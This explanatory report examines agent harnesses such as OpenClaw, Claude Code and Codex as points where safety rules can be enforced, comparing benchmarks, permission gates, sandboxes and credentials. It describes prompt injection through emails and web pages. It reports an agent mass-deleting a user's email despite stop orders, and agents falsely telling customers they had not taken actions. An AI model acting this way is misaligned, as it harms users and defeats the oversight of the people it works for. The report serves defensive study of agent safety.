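# Control of Agent Harnesses as a Chokepoint for AI Safety

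## What is an agent harness, and what would make it a chokepoint?

An agent harness is the software that turns an AI language model's output into actions. A language model on its own produces only text. The harness reads that text, runs any commands it contains, records what happened, and feeds the results back so that the model can generate the next step. Coding assistants that edit files and personal assistants that answer email both work this way. Because a model needs a harness to act, the harness is an obvious place to apply safety rules, and their effect then depends heavily on who controls it.

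A model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a procedure for running them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI for their leading models, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) describes a model as a text-in, text-out machine that retains nothing between calls. The harness writes the prompts, executes the tools, stores the sessions and enforces the guardrails, and it produces what looks like memory or initiative. Model and harness together make an agent, and according to Grootendorst, the same model in four different harnesses makes four quite different agents. Raschka notes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that people tend to treat the model and the agent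 product as one thing, which is easy to do when one company sells both under nearly the same name, as Anthropic does with its model Claude and its harness Claude Code.

The fullest definition comes from Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a July 2026 report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau. Liu defines a harness as a system that mediates between model output and external action, maintains state from one model call to the next, constrains which actions the model can select, and keeps memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. Liu contrasts this with an older design, the agentic workflow, in which a developer writes the sequence of steps and the model fills in some of them. In a harness, the model chooses the steps and the developer sets the conditions under which it may do so. A regulator can therefore read a workflow's pipeline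 to find out what it will do, but can read only the conditions set by a harness.

Liu also distinguishes the harness from the environment and the platform. The environment is the world in which the agent acts, including files, browsers, databases and other programs. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent, such as an application marketplace or a model company's access service. If a coding agent proposes to delete a file, the file is part of the environment, the store that supplied the agent is a platform, and the harness either carries out the deletion or blocks it. In practice, the categories can overlap. WhatsApp is a platform when it delivers a user's instructions to an agent, but it is also part of the environment when the agent uses it to write to the user's dentist.

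### OpenClaw and the model companies' own harnesses

The best-known harness from outside the model companies is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent systems. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, the project changed its name twice in three days. It became OpenClaw in late January 2026 and within four days had gained 60,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. By late April it had more than 360,000 stars and over three million monthly users. Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, and a foundation runs the project.

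OpenClaw's maintainers describe it as a self-hosted gateway, a single long-running process that connects chat apps to an AI agent and runs on the user's own computer or a server. The user supplies an access key from a model provider, then messages the agent from apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Slack or Discord. Grootendorst counts over 30 such channels. The gateway's operator is the person or organisation that installs it, holds its keys and sets its rules. The operator of a personal assistant is usually also its user, but in a team the two may differ.

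OpenClaw does not depend on any one model. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen models among those OpenClaw supports. An operator can also do without a model provider by connecting OpenClaw to an open-weight model on their own machine, and Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* explains how.

Skills extend what the agent can do. A skill is a folder with a text file, SKILL.md, that holds a name, a short description and written instructions for a task, often with scripts alongside. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the harness shows the model only a list of each skill's name, description and location, and the agent loads the full instructions when a task calls for them. Users can install skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry, or use the same command to install them from a Git repository or a local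 folder without going through ClawHub. The maintainers tell users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code because, as Liu explains, a skill is in effect a program even if it is plain text, since the model reads it and the harness then lets the model act on it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting harnesses to outside tools and data. A company that wants agents to use its calendar or database can publish an MCP server, a program that lists the available operations. Any harness that supports MCP can then call those operations. Often a skill describes a procedure and an MCP server provides the operations it needs. OpenClaw can call other people's MCP servers and also act as one.

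Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses that each company makes for its own models. Both began as coding tools, and Liu lists both as closed software, in contrast to OpenClaw, which has a permissive MIT licence. That label is doubtful for Codex, because OpenClaw's maintainers cite an August 2026 description by OpenAI of its harness as open-source. A bigger difference than the licence is who trains and serves the model, who writes the harness, and who runs it. With Claude Code, Anthropic normally does the first two and the user does the third. With OpenClaw, a model provider does the first, a foundation the second and an operator the third, and they have no common owner and often no contract covering all of them.

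One kind of harness can also run inside the other. OpenClaw can hand a turn of work to Codex or an installed copy of Claude Code while still managing the chat channels, sessions, policy and stored state. With some settings, Claude Code executes the commands and OpenClaw checks them against the operator's allowlist. An agent can therefore use two harnesses at once. OpenClaw's maintainers expect this to become more common because AI labs increasingly train and evaluate their models inside their own harnesses.

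### Eight layers

Liu divides an agent system into eight layers, each dealing with a different question. Liu bases the scheme on the source code of open harnesses and, more cautiously, on documentation and reverse engineering of closed ones, and offers it as an aid to analysis, not a standard. The examples here come from OpenClaw's documentation.

| Layer | What it settles | Example in OpenClaw |
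|---|---|---|
| 8 | How people start, watch, interrupt or resume the agent | Chat channels, browser dashboard |
| 7 | What persists between turns and after an interruption | Saved session transcripts |
| 6 | How the loop of steps runs, branches and stops | Time limit on each model attempt |
| 5 | When a proposed action may become a real one | Approval rules for commands, choice of sandbox |
| 4 | Which tools the agent has, and with what credentials | Command line, browser, MCP servers |
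| 3 | What text the model receives at each call | System prompt, list of skills, workspace files |
| 2 | How calls reach a model, and what happens if one fails | Provider plugins, fallback models |
| 1 | Which model generates the text | Whatever the operator selects |

Layer 1 is the model, and layers 2 to 8 make up the harness. A safety rule fits most naturally in layer 5, which contains the permission gate and the choice of sandbox. The permission gate allows an action, blocks it or asks a person to decide. The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. The other layers matter too. For example, layer 4 limits which tools the agent could misuse, and layer 7 keeps the records needed to reconstruct an accident.

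A product may also implement very little of a layer that the scheme includes. Liu writes that every harness in the comparison caps the number of times the loop can repeat. Li and colleagues found that the March 2026 version of OpenClaw let the agent repeat the loop indefinitely by default. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation now gives a limit of 48 hours for each model attempt. This limits time, not the number of steps, and an operator can set it to unlimited.

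### One request, step by step

Suppose a freelancer asks her OpenClaw agent over WhatsApp to add up the invoices she received by email last month and put the totals in a spreadsheet.

The message has to reach the gateway first. OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* guide explains that the software connects as a linked device, as WhatsApp on a laptop does, rather than through a business interface. The operator sets up the link by scanning a QR code. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* page, the gateway holds this and every other chat connection on the machine. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could stop the request here by unlinking the device or closing the account. The operator could stop it too. By default, the gateway does not act on messages from an unknown sender until the operator approves a pairing request, which expires after an hour.

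Next the harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will see. It finds the freelancer's current session, loads the list of skills, and joins OpenClaw's base instructions to her workspace files and her message. The harness maker influences the context because its programmers wrote the base instructions and the code that arranges everything. The operator can alter the result with a plugin that adds text before the model call or, in some configurations, shortens the list of available tools.

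The gateway then sends the context to the model provider with the operator's access key. The provider could refuse the request or revoke the key, and it may have trained the model to decline such work. If the freelancer runs an open-weight model on her own computer, no outside company is involved in this step. The model's reply contains either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something.

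In this case the model selects a skill for processing invoices, and the agent loads its instructions. The marketplace, ClawHub, can scan skills and block downloads, so it could have intervened earlier, when someone published the skill or when the freelancer downloaded it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that OpenClaw banned the accounts behind five malicious skills found there. If the freelancer had copied the folder from a friend, ClawHub would not have been involved.

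Following the skill, the model proposes a command that runs a Python script to read the invoices and write the totals. The permission gate then applies. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page describes five modes for commands on the operator's machine. "Deny" blocks them all. "Allowlist" runs only those that match a list, and "ask" does the same but consults a person about the rest. "Auto" sends eligible unlisted commands to a reviewer, which can allow one once, refuse it or pass it to a person. "Full" runs commands without the ordinary prompts. The list can be narrow enough to permit Python for only one named script. When a person approves a script, the harness tries to tie the approval to that exact file, and if the file changes before it runs, the command fails. If the gate needs an answer and nobody is there to give one, the command is refused by default.

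All of this takes place on the machine that will run the command, so the decision belongs to the operator, who may never have made it. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* page states that sandboxing is off by default and commands run on the gateway's own machine without prompts, on the assumption that one trusted person uses the software. The freelancer who never opened the settings is therefore not asked to approve commands before they run.

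Li and colleagues point out that without a sandbox, the script runs with the full privileges of the user account that started OpenClaw. That usually means it can reach everything the freelancer can. In OpenClaw's default container sandbox, it would run as an unprivileged user with no network connection. The harness adds the script's output to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply, which the harness sends back through WhatsApp.

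The repetition matters because the context now includes text from strangers. One of those invoices might contain a line telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to some address. A model receives its user's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions in the email. This is called prompt injection. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising a web page that contains hidden text telling it to disclose private information. Li and colleagues argue that the danger becomes serious when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to act on outside services. The invoice agent has all three. At that point, they write, injection becomes a way round authorisation rather than just a matter of bad text, since the attacker borrows permissions that the user granted to the agent. A permission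 gate could still block the forwarding command if someone had configured it to do so.

The OpenClaw Foundation was not involved while this was happening. Its contributors wrote the checks and chose the defaults, but the software runs on the freelancer's computer. By default, it contacts the Foundation only to check for new versions, and the operator can turn that off. The Foundation's influence therefore comes from the software it releases. Anthropic, by contrast, normally answers every model call from Claude Code on its own servers, so it can refuse the next call even if the user has modified the local copy of the harness.

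### Four tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a place that most activity must pass through, controlled by few enough parties that a rule set there takes effect. The technical ability to block an action is not enough: the freelancer's own settings can block anything, but most agents' activity doesn't pass through them, so they aren't a chokepoint for AI agents in general. Four conditions have to hold, and each needs checking separately for the messaging platform, the harness maker, the model provider, the marketplace and the operator.

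For something to be a chokepoint, most agent activity has to pass through it. The relevant measure is the number of consequential actions, and popularity is a poor guide to that. GitHub stars show interest, and Li and colleagues warn against treating them as a sign of adoption by businesses. A harness with a thousand users who have given it their bank logins matters more here than one with a million users who ask it about the weather.

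A chokepoint must be run by only a few parties. Whether harnesses meet this condition depends heavily on whether one counts developers or operators. A single foundation publishes OpenClaw, but Li and colleagues cite checks from late March 2026 that found roughly 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, presumably run by very many operators. They also classify more than 50 derivatives from other developers, and the MIT licence lets anyone make another.

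Those parties must be able to see what matters. In the invoice example, WhatsApp carries only the request and the reply. The model provider receives the context and returns the proposed command, but it learns what the command did only if the harness sends the result back. The gateway handles the whole sequence. Liu treats this as the main technical reason for governing the harness separately. Tests of the model cannot reveal a memory file that an attacker altered two sessions earlier, nor can tests of the finished application reveal what the harness lost when it condensed a long conversation. The argument is good but incomplete, because only whoever runs the gateway can see the whole sequence. With self-hosted software that is the operator, who may be the person a rule is meant to restrain.

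Finally, users must not be able to bypass it easily. A user who meets a restriction can switch to another harness, model or chat channel, and the harder it is to switch, the more unwelcome a rule can be before people leave. A basic harness takes little work to build. Grootendorst and a co-author wrote a teaching example, TinyAgent, that uses about 600 lines of Python to turn an open-weight model on a local machine into an agent. It has no chat connections and is not meant for real use, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to replace a mature product, which holds a user's memories, skills and connected accounts.

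Liu's United Nations University report advises public institutions to insist on open protocols and the ability to change model suppliers, because a buyer tied to one vendor has to accept its price rises and changes of terms. This is sensible advice for buyers, but it weakens chokepoints, since a supplier will struggle to enforce rules its customers dislike if they can easily leave. Liu's own proposals mostly avoid this problem, because a ministry can write approval rules into the contract for its own agents whether or not anyone else does. Restraining someone who prefers an agent without such rules is harder, and requires all four conditions to hold at once.

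## How much does the harness change what an agent does?

Researchers measure the effect of a harness by running one model on the same tasks in several harnesses and comparing the scores. In a well-known early example from 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng publicised figures for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model solved 48.1% of them in a single attempt, and up to 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work. Both the model and the test are now outdated. Comparisons from 2026 use longer tasks and mostly find smaller gaps between harnesses, though the gaps vary a lot. A few studies measure safety as well as task success.

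### The same model in four harnesses

*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai et al., 2026) contains 60 tasks of the kind people give to personal agents, such as scheduling meetings by email or clipping the goals from a football recording. Ten test safety, for example by hiding a prompt injection in a document. Each task runs in an isolated container with a real harness and a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. Grading combines fixed rules, checks on what the agent changed, and a model that judges whatever rules cannot assess.

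In OpenClaw, 19 models scored between 19.3% and 62.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at an average cost of $1.29 per task, and GPT 5.5 came second with 58.2% at $0.63. Ding and colleagues then ran four models in OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Hermes Agent, an open-source harness from Nous Research. The table shows each score and the average cost per task.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent | Best minus worst |
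|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 50.3% ($0.33) | 48.4% ($0.61) | 56.8% ($0.57) | 50.7% ($0.44) | 8.4 points |
| GLM 5 | 42.6% ($0.19) | 31.0% ($0.21) | 38.9% ($0.13) | 46.4% ($0.44) | 15.4 points |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2% ($0.44) | 29.9% ($0.15) | 35.3% ($0.15) | 48.1% ($0.26) | 18.2 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8% ($0.12) | 32.0% ($0.09) | 35.8% ($0.06) | 37.1% ($0.11) | 5.1 points |

Switching the harness changed MiMo V2 Pro's score by 18 points, slightly more than the 16.5-point gap between the best and worst of these four models in OpenClaw. The ranking changed too, with MiniMax M2.7 last in OpenClaw but second in Claude Code.

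Claude Code's low scores are hard to interpret. It was the slowest harness for three of the four models, and when time ran out the graders marked whatever the agent had produced so far. None of the four models is Anthropic's, so Claude Code was always working with a model it was not built for. *kw-bench* (2026), another benchmark of practical work, shows why that can be a disadvantage. Over a run, Claude Code sent 6.78 million characters of tool output back to the model, compared with 291,000 for the independent harness OpenCode. One reason is that Claude Code returns PDF files as page images, which suit Claude's vision but burden other models, and resends those images with every later call.

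The ranking reverses on other work. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), which tests patent tasks, the same six models averaged 30.3 in Claude Code, 25.4 in Codex, 24.6 in OpenClaw and 24.1 in Hermes Agent. But Claude Opus did best in Hermes Agent, not in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Which harness works best seems to depend on the model and the job.

### Differences in safety

A harness that completes more tasks may also complete more harmful ones, so success rates are a poor measure of safety. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 328 cases in which hostile content enters an agent's memory, skills, tools or files and can cause harm later, when the user asks for something innocent. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the attack stops earlier. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 62.3 in Codex, where attacks succeeded in 4.0% of scored runs, and 39.4 in Claude Code, where they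 succeeded in 16.9%. It scored 55.4 in OpenClaw, but this is not directly comparable because it was tested on fewer cases. Within Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model.

The 23-point gap between Codex and Claude Code comes from tests of only one model, whose developer also makes Codex. Zhang and colleagues also ran each case only once, using the most permissive settings that let the agent work unattended. The test therefore shows how the model-harness pairs behave with most permission checks off, which is a common but not the only way to run an agent.

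Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, varied the parts of a harness more carefully. Four open-weight models handled 156 cases at a simulated bank, under rules adapted from EU law. The five harnesses differed in how the model got the bank's manual, how much customer history it received, and whether a second copy of the model reviewed each action first. Across harnesses, the share of cases handled correctly varied by only 1.9 percentage points for one model but by 11.5 for another, Qwen3.8-flash-next. That model ranked first of the four with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the manual. The difference in harness effects between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so this evidence is only suggestive.

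The reviewer's benefit is better established. The reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% of cases to 6.4% without causing more wrongful refusals, although the model had to read about 1.8 times as much text. It made no difference in cases involving a rule that lets customers withdraw from a loan within 14 days, probably because the reviewer miscounted the days in the same way as the agent.

However, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the harness had little overall effect on safety scores. The study scored 60,112 answers that six models gave either directly or through one of three kinds of scaffold (another word for harness). The scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than two points. The third, which splits a question between several model calls, lowered it by 7.3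 points, apparently because most of those calls never received the answer options.

But these benchmarks grade answers to questions. They don't involve actions such as forwarding a mailbox or cancelling a loan, so they don't test most of what distinguishes Codex from OpenClaw. The average also hides large changes in opposite directions. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the scaffold that splits questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that safety needs to be tested in each configuration. Huyut and Zhang and colleagues, who found larger effects, recommend something similar.

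### Adding a governance procedure to the prompt

A harness maker can also write rules into the text the model sees. This is much easier than building a permission gate, but it relies on the model to comply. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) put a procedure of about 5,200 characters before each task in CHI-Bench, a set of 75 simulated healthcare cases. The procedure covered how to work through a case, how to check the result, and which decisions an agent should never make alone.

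Claude Opus 4.8's success rate at prior authorisation, in which a doctor's office seeks an insurer's approval for treatment, rose from 24% to 40%. Its success rate on the insurer's side of the process rose from 8% to 16%. Weaker models gained little or nothing. The average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.330 to 0.333 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and fell from 0.431 to 0.393 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

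The Qwen model did better with a single sentence telling it to re-read everything it wrote to confirm that the system had saved it. With that instruction it scored 0.590, and its full successes rose from 2 in 20 to 4 in 20. With a 1,200-character version of the procedure, it scored 0.478. Johnson and Naimi's explanation is that a long procedure competes with the task for a model's limited reasoning capacity, so only models with capacity to spare can benefit.

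Spare capacity does not guarantee a benefit, though. GPT-5.6-sol completed 7 of 25 prior-authorisation cases both with and without the procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 12% to 32% on those cases, but its average score on the insurer's side fell by 0.248. Johnson and Naimi attribute such splits to a model having capacity for one kind of task but not another. That explanation is hard to check unless someone measures capacity separately from the gain. The samples are also small, with 5 to 25 tasks per comparison, and the difference between 2 and 4 successes in 20 could easily be chance.

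The largest improvement came from replacing the general procedure with a description of what would count as finishing each case, drawn from that case's policy and published standards. With that description, Opus 4.8 completed 68% of prior-authorisation cases in a single attempt. The makers of a general-purpose harness cannot write the description in advance because they don't know the task, but an operator or someone writing a specialised skill might be able to.

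### How errors compound

The bank's reviewer and the re-reading sentence both work by catching errors before they spread, which matters more in longer tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p, the harness catches and repairs a share c of the errors, and any error it misses ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing checks its work, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the harness catches half the errors, the effective reliability per step rises to 99.5% and the task succeeds about 61% of the time. If it catches a third, roughly the share of violations that Huyut's reviewer removed, the task succeeds about 51% of the time.

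This calculation assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, and that the check is equally good at every step. Real agents don't meet these assumptions. If the same number of errors is concentrated in a few difficult tasks, more of the other tasks succeed than the formula predicts. A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots will miss the same error every time, as with the 14-day rule. Agents also recover from some of their own mistakes. The figures illustrate how quickly small errors accumulate and are not a forecast for any product.

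By the same formula, a better model gains less from the harness on a task of the same length. If reliability per step rises to 99.9%, a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time without checks and 95% of the time with half the errors caught, so the harness adds 5 points instead of 24. But if people then give the better model 1,000-step tasks, the figures return to 37% and 61%.

### Will better models make harnesses matter less?

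*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that "post-training ate the harness". Developers now train models on agentic work, so a model may have learned what to try next, how to recover from a failed step and when to stop. A harness that provides this guidance would then add little.

In three comparisons, changing the harness had little effect on how well most models performed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, which were not optimised for any one family of models. It found no significant difference in the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 could complete. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, passed 34 of 45 tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code, within one task of its results in the current release. *SWE-Bench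 Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software repair tasks. Scores differed between harnesses by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models.

In that last result, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks or more in every harness, which leaves little room for a gap. Dan and colleagues also report results on 51 especially hard tasks. Kimi K3 solved 45 of these in two harnesses and 41 in the third, a gap of nearly 8 percentage points, and Inkling solved between 21 and 32, a gap of over 21 points. GLM-5.3's score still hardly changed between harnesses. The hard subset is small, but it suggests that part of the apparent fading comes from tests that have become too easy.

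*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) supports this reading. The study compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. OpenCode's advantage in repairing reported faults shrank from 6 points with the oldest Qwen model to 2.67 points with the newest. Only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode when writing whole programs from scratch. On that task, moving Qwen3.7-Max from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code raised its score from 42.9 to 52.3.

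*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the prediction that scaffolds matter less as models become more capable, using three scaffolds, five models and preregistered hypotheses. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the prediction failed, and the most capable model gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder questions. There is less evidence for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models in any such comparison. On 32 web-design tasks in *RefCraft* (2026), it scored 49.2 in OpenCode, 51.3 in Claude Code and 53.0 in Codex, a modest gap on a small sample.

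So harness differences seem to fade on familiar, well-defined tasks and to persist or even grow on long, open-ended ones. Differences in cost show less sign of fading. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the units of text providers charge for) in one of Dan and colleagues' harnesses as in another, with nearly the same success rate.

None of these comparisons tracks how safety changes between model generations. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes a distinction that may help here. Parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve, while parts that impose structure, such as separate roles, do not obviously depend on the model's strength. A limit on which accounts an agent can reach is structural, since a more capable model does not make it redundant.

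### Testing the model and harness together

If the same model can be safer in one harness than in another, testing the model alone cannot show whether a product is safe. Some public rankings already score models and harnesses together. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 58 and Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 53. These scores help a buyer choose between the two products, but they cannot show whether the five-point difference comes from the model or the harness. Finding that out requires running each model in both harnesses.

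Testers also need to read the record of what the agent did. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of violations the agent told the customer it had not taken an action it had just taken. Anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded these as correct refusals.

Testing a model and harness together is manageable for a company that makes both. Anthropic, for example, can run each new Claude model in Claude Code before releasing it. Testing is much harder for OpenClaw. Ding and colleagues' main results cover only 31 of the 76 possible pairings of their 19 models and four harnesses, and operators then change the settings and install skills. When Ding and colleagues added skills to OpenClaw, all four models they tested scored 0.5 to 10.9 points lower on the safety tasks. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten such tasks, but a safety result for OpenClaw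 with one model and no added skills clearly doesn't establish how safe a particular operator's version is.

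## Which safety rules can a harness enforce, and who can switch them off?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action without her approval. The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she ordered it to stop by instant message. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes her post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she killed every process on it.

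TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. According to the database entry, Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. This happens when a long session fills the model's context and the harness replaces older text with a shorter version. A large inbox fills the context sooner than a small one, which may be why the problem never appeared with the test inbox.

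Yue had set a sensible rule, but it existed only as text for the model to read. Once compaction removed that text, nothing in her setup enforced the rule.

### Prompt, harness code and runtime

A rule for an agent can sit in the prompt, in the harness's code, or in a runtime beneath the harness. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that a rule in the prompt makes bad actions less likely but does not enforce compliance.

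Harness code can block an action. A permission gate's rules survive compaction because they are not part of the model's context. But the gate is part of the harness, and some harnesses let plugins, or even the agent, change how the harness works.

A runtime beneath the harness addresses that weakness. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes the company's version, OpenShell, which isolates agents and controls their access to files, networks and credentials. The program that coordinates the agents first has OpenShell create a runtime with a given policy. The harness then starts inside that runtime, together with its plugins, tools and MCP servers. If the agent delegates work to another agent, the second agent gets its own runtime, with limits it cannot exceed. The coordinating program also runs under a policy.

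OpenShell is in place before the agent takes its first step, so the agent cannot opt out of it. A harness could instead offer a sandbox as a tool the model can choose to use, but NVIDIA argues that a security control is not effective if the agent can decline to use it. Kaptein and colleagues similarly distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses to consult the rules, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check.

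NVIDIA goes further and calls the harness a poor place for any security guarantee. Its main reason is that software designed to be modified cannot reliably prevent its own modification. It also argues that safety logic in a harness contains assumptions about how models behave, which become outdated as models improve. The first reason is strong for harnesses such as Pi and DeepSeek Harness, which expose much of their internals to plugins, but weaker for a harness whose files and settings the agent cannot write to.

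A runtime also has less information than the harness. OpenShell could block all requests to delete email, but it could not check whether Yue had agreed to a particular deletion unless her approval also passed through it. NVIDIA, which has an interest in its own runtime being adopted, accepts that the harness helps guide an agent and that a runtime can faithfully enforce a mistaken policy.

Moving a control lower down can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and no outside component could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside, so Claude could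 still help the user fix a fault.

### Eight enforcement mechanisms

Most agent products combine several of the mechanisms in this table. Each can operate in the harness, in a runtime or in an outside service.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What it decides | Harm it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | The agent and the type of action | Whether this agent may ever do this | Any use of a forbidden tool | What the agent did beforehand |
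| Permission gate | One proposed action, sometimes with recent context | Allow, block or ask a person | A destructive command | Harm spread over several innocent-looking actions |
| Sandbox | An attempt to reach a file or network address | Whether it lies inside the boundary | Damage to other files, leaks to unapproved servers | Harm inside the boundary or through an approved service |
| Scoped credential | A request to an outside service | Whether the credential covers that operation | Deletion by an agent that may only read | Misuse of the operations it does cover |
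| Agent identity | The identity attached to a request | Whose permissions apply | An agent acting with all of its user's access | Whether the agent is following a stranger's instruction |
| Action log | Prompts, decisions and results | Nothing at the time | A repeat of the same failure | Why an authorised action happened |
| Spending or step limit | A running total | Whether the task may continue | Endless loops and large bills | A cheap action that does great damage |
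| Stop control | A signal from a person | Whether to halt | Further damage | Anything that nobody notices in time |

An allow-list can cover whole tools or particular commands. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex with rules for particular commands. One rule lets Codex view a proposed code change without asking, while others can block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them.

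Permission gates that require a person's approval depend on that person paying attention. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of requests, and it reports that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. Some of those approvals were surely correct, so 93% is not an error rate. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which becomes harder when several agents work at once.

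Both companies now use a model to decide some of these requests. In Codex, a reviewing agent receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve low-risk actions and riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. Claude Code's equivalent blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. If an agent attempted ten such actions and the reviewer's errors were independent, at least one would get through 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). Anthropic therefore recommends using the reviewer inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

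A sandbox needs to restrict both files and network connections. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could leak the files it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. A sandbox also makes many actions safe enough to run without asking permission, and Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. But isolation can hide an agent from its owner's security software. Companies that use Claude Cowork found that their monitoring tools could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. For now, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve the event logs afterwards, which it concedes is no substitute for live monitoring.

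Credentials determine what an agent can do once it reaches an outside service. NVIDIA recommends narrow, short-lived credentials, and considers it safer still to keep them where the agent cannot read them. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's protected store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session. The token can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

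That limited token is also a simple form of agent identity, because it lets the service distinguish the agent from the user. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) reports that Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that manage many agents, gives each agent a defined identity and explicit permissions. Kaptein and colleagues propose registering each agent with an owner, a purpose and a digital fingerprint of its definition. A changed agent would then fail the fingerprint check until someone registered it again. Anthropic has not decided whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's, and suspects that the answer is a mixture.

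Harness logs contain more than ordinary security logs. At OpenAI, ordinary logs record that a process started or a file changed. Codex's logs also record the user's request, the approval decisions and the tool results, which help explain why. When an alarm goes off, a separate AI agent studies these records and passes its analysis to the security team. But if a hidden instruction in a document has misled the agent being logged, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. NVIDIA advises keeping the log below the harness, where that agent cannot change it.

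A harness can enforce spending and step limits without judging what the agent is doing. These limits can stop an agent stuck in a loop, but they may not stop one from deleting an inbox, which can take few steps and cost very little.

### What would have stopped the inbox deletion?

The surest protection for Yue would have been a credential that could read email but not delete it. She had asked only for suggestions, so the agent did not need to delete anything. The mail service would then have refused any request to delete, regardless of what the model had forgotten. In Claude Cowork, an administrator or user can similarly let the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them.

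A permission gate would also have worked if it had covered the tool the agent used on her mail and she had set it to ask, because she would have received a request before the first deletion. But if she had later wanted the agent to delete hundreds of messages, she would have received either hundreds of requests or one request with a long list, and judging by Anthropic's figures, she might not have read them closely.

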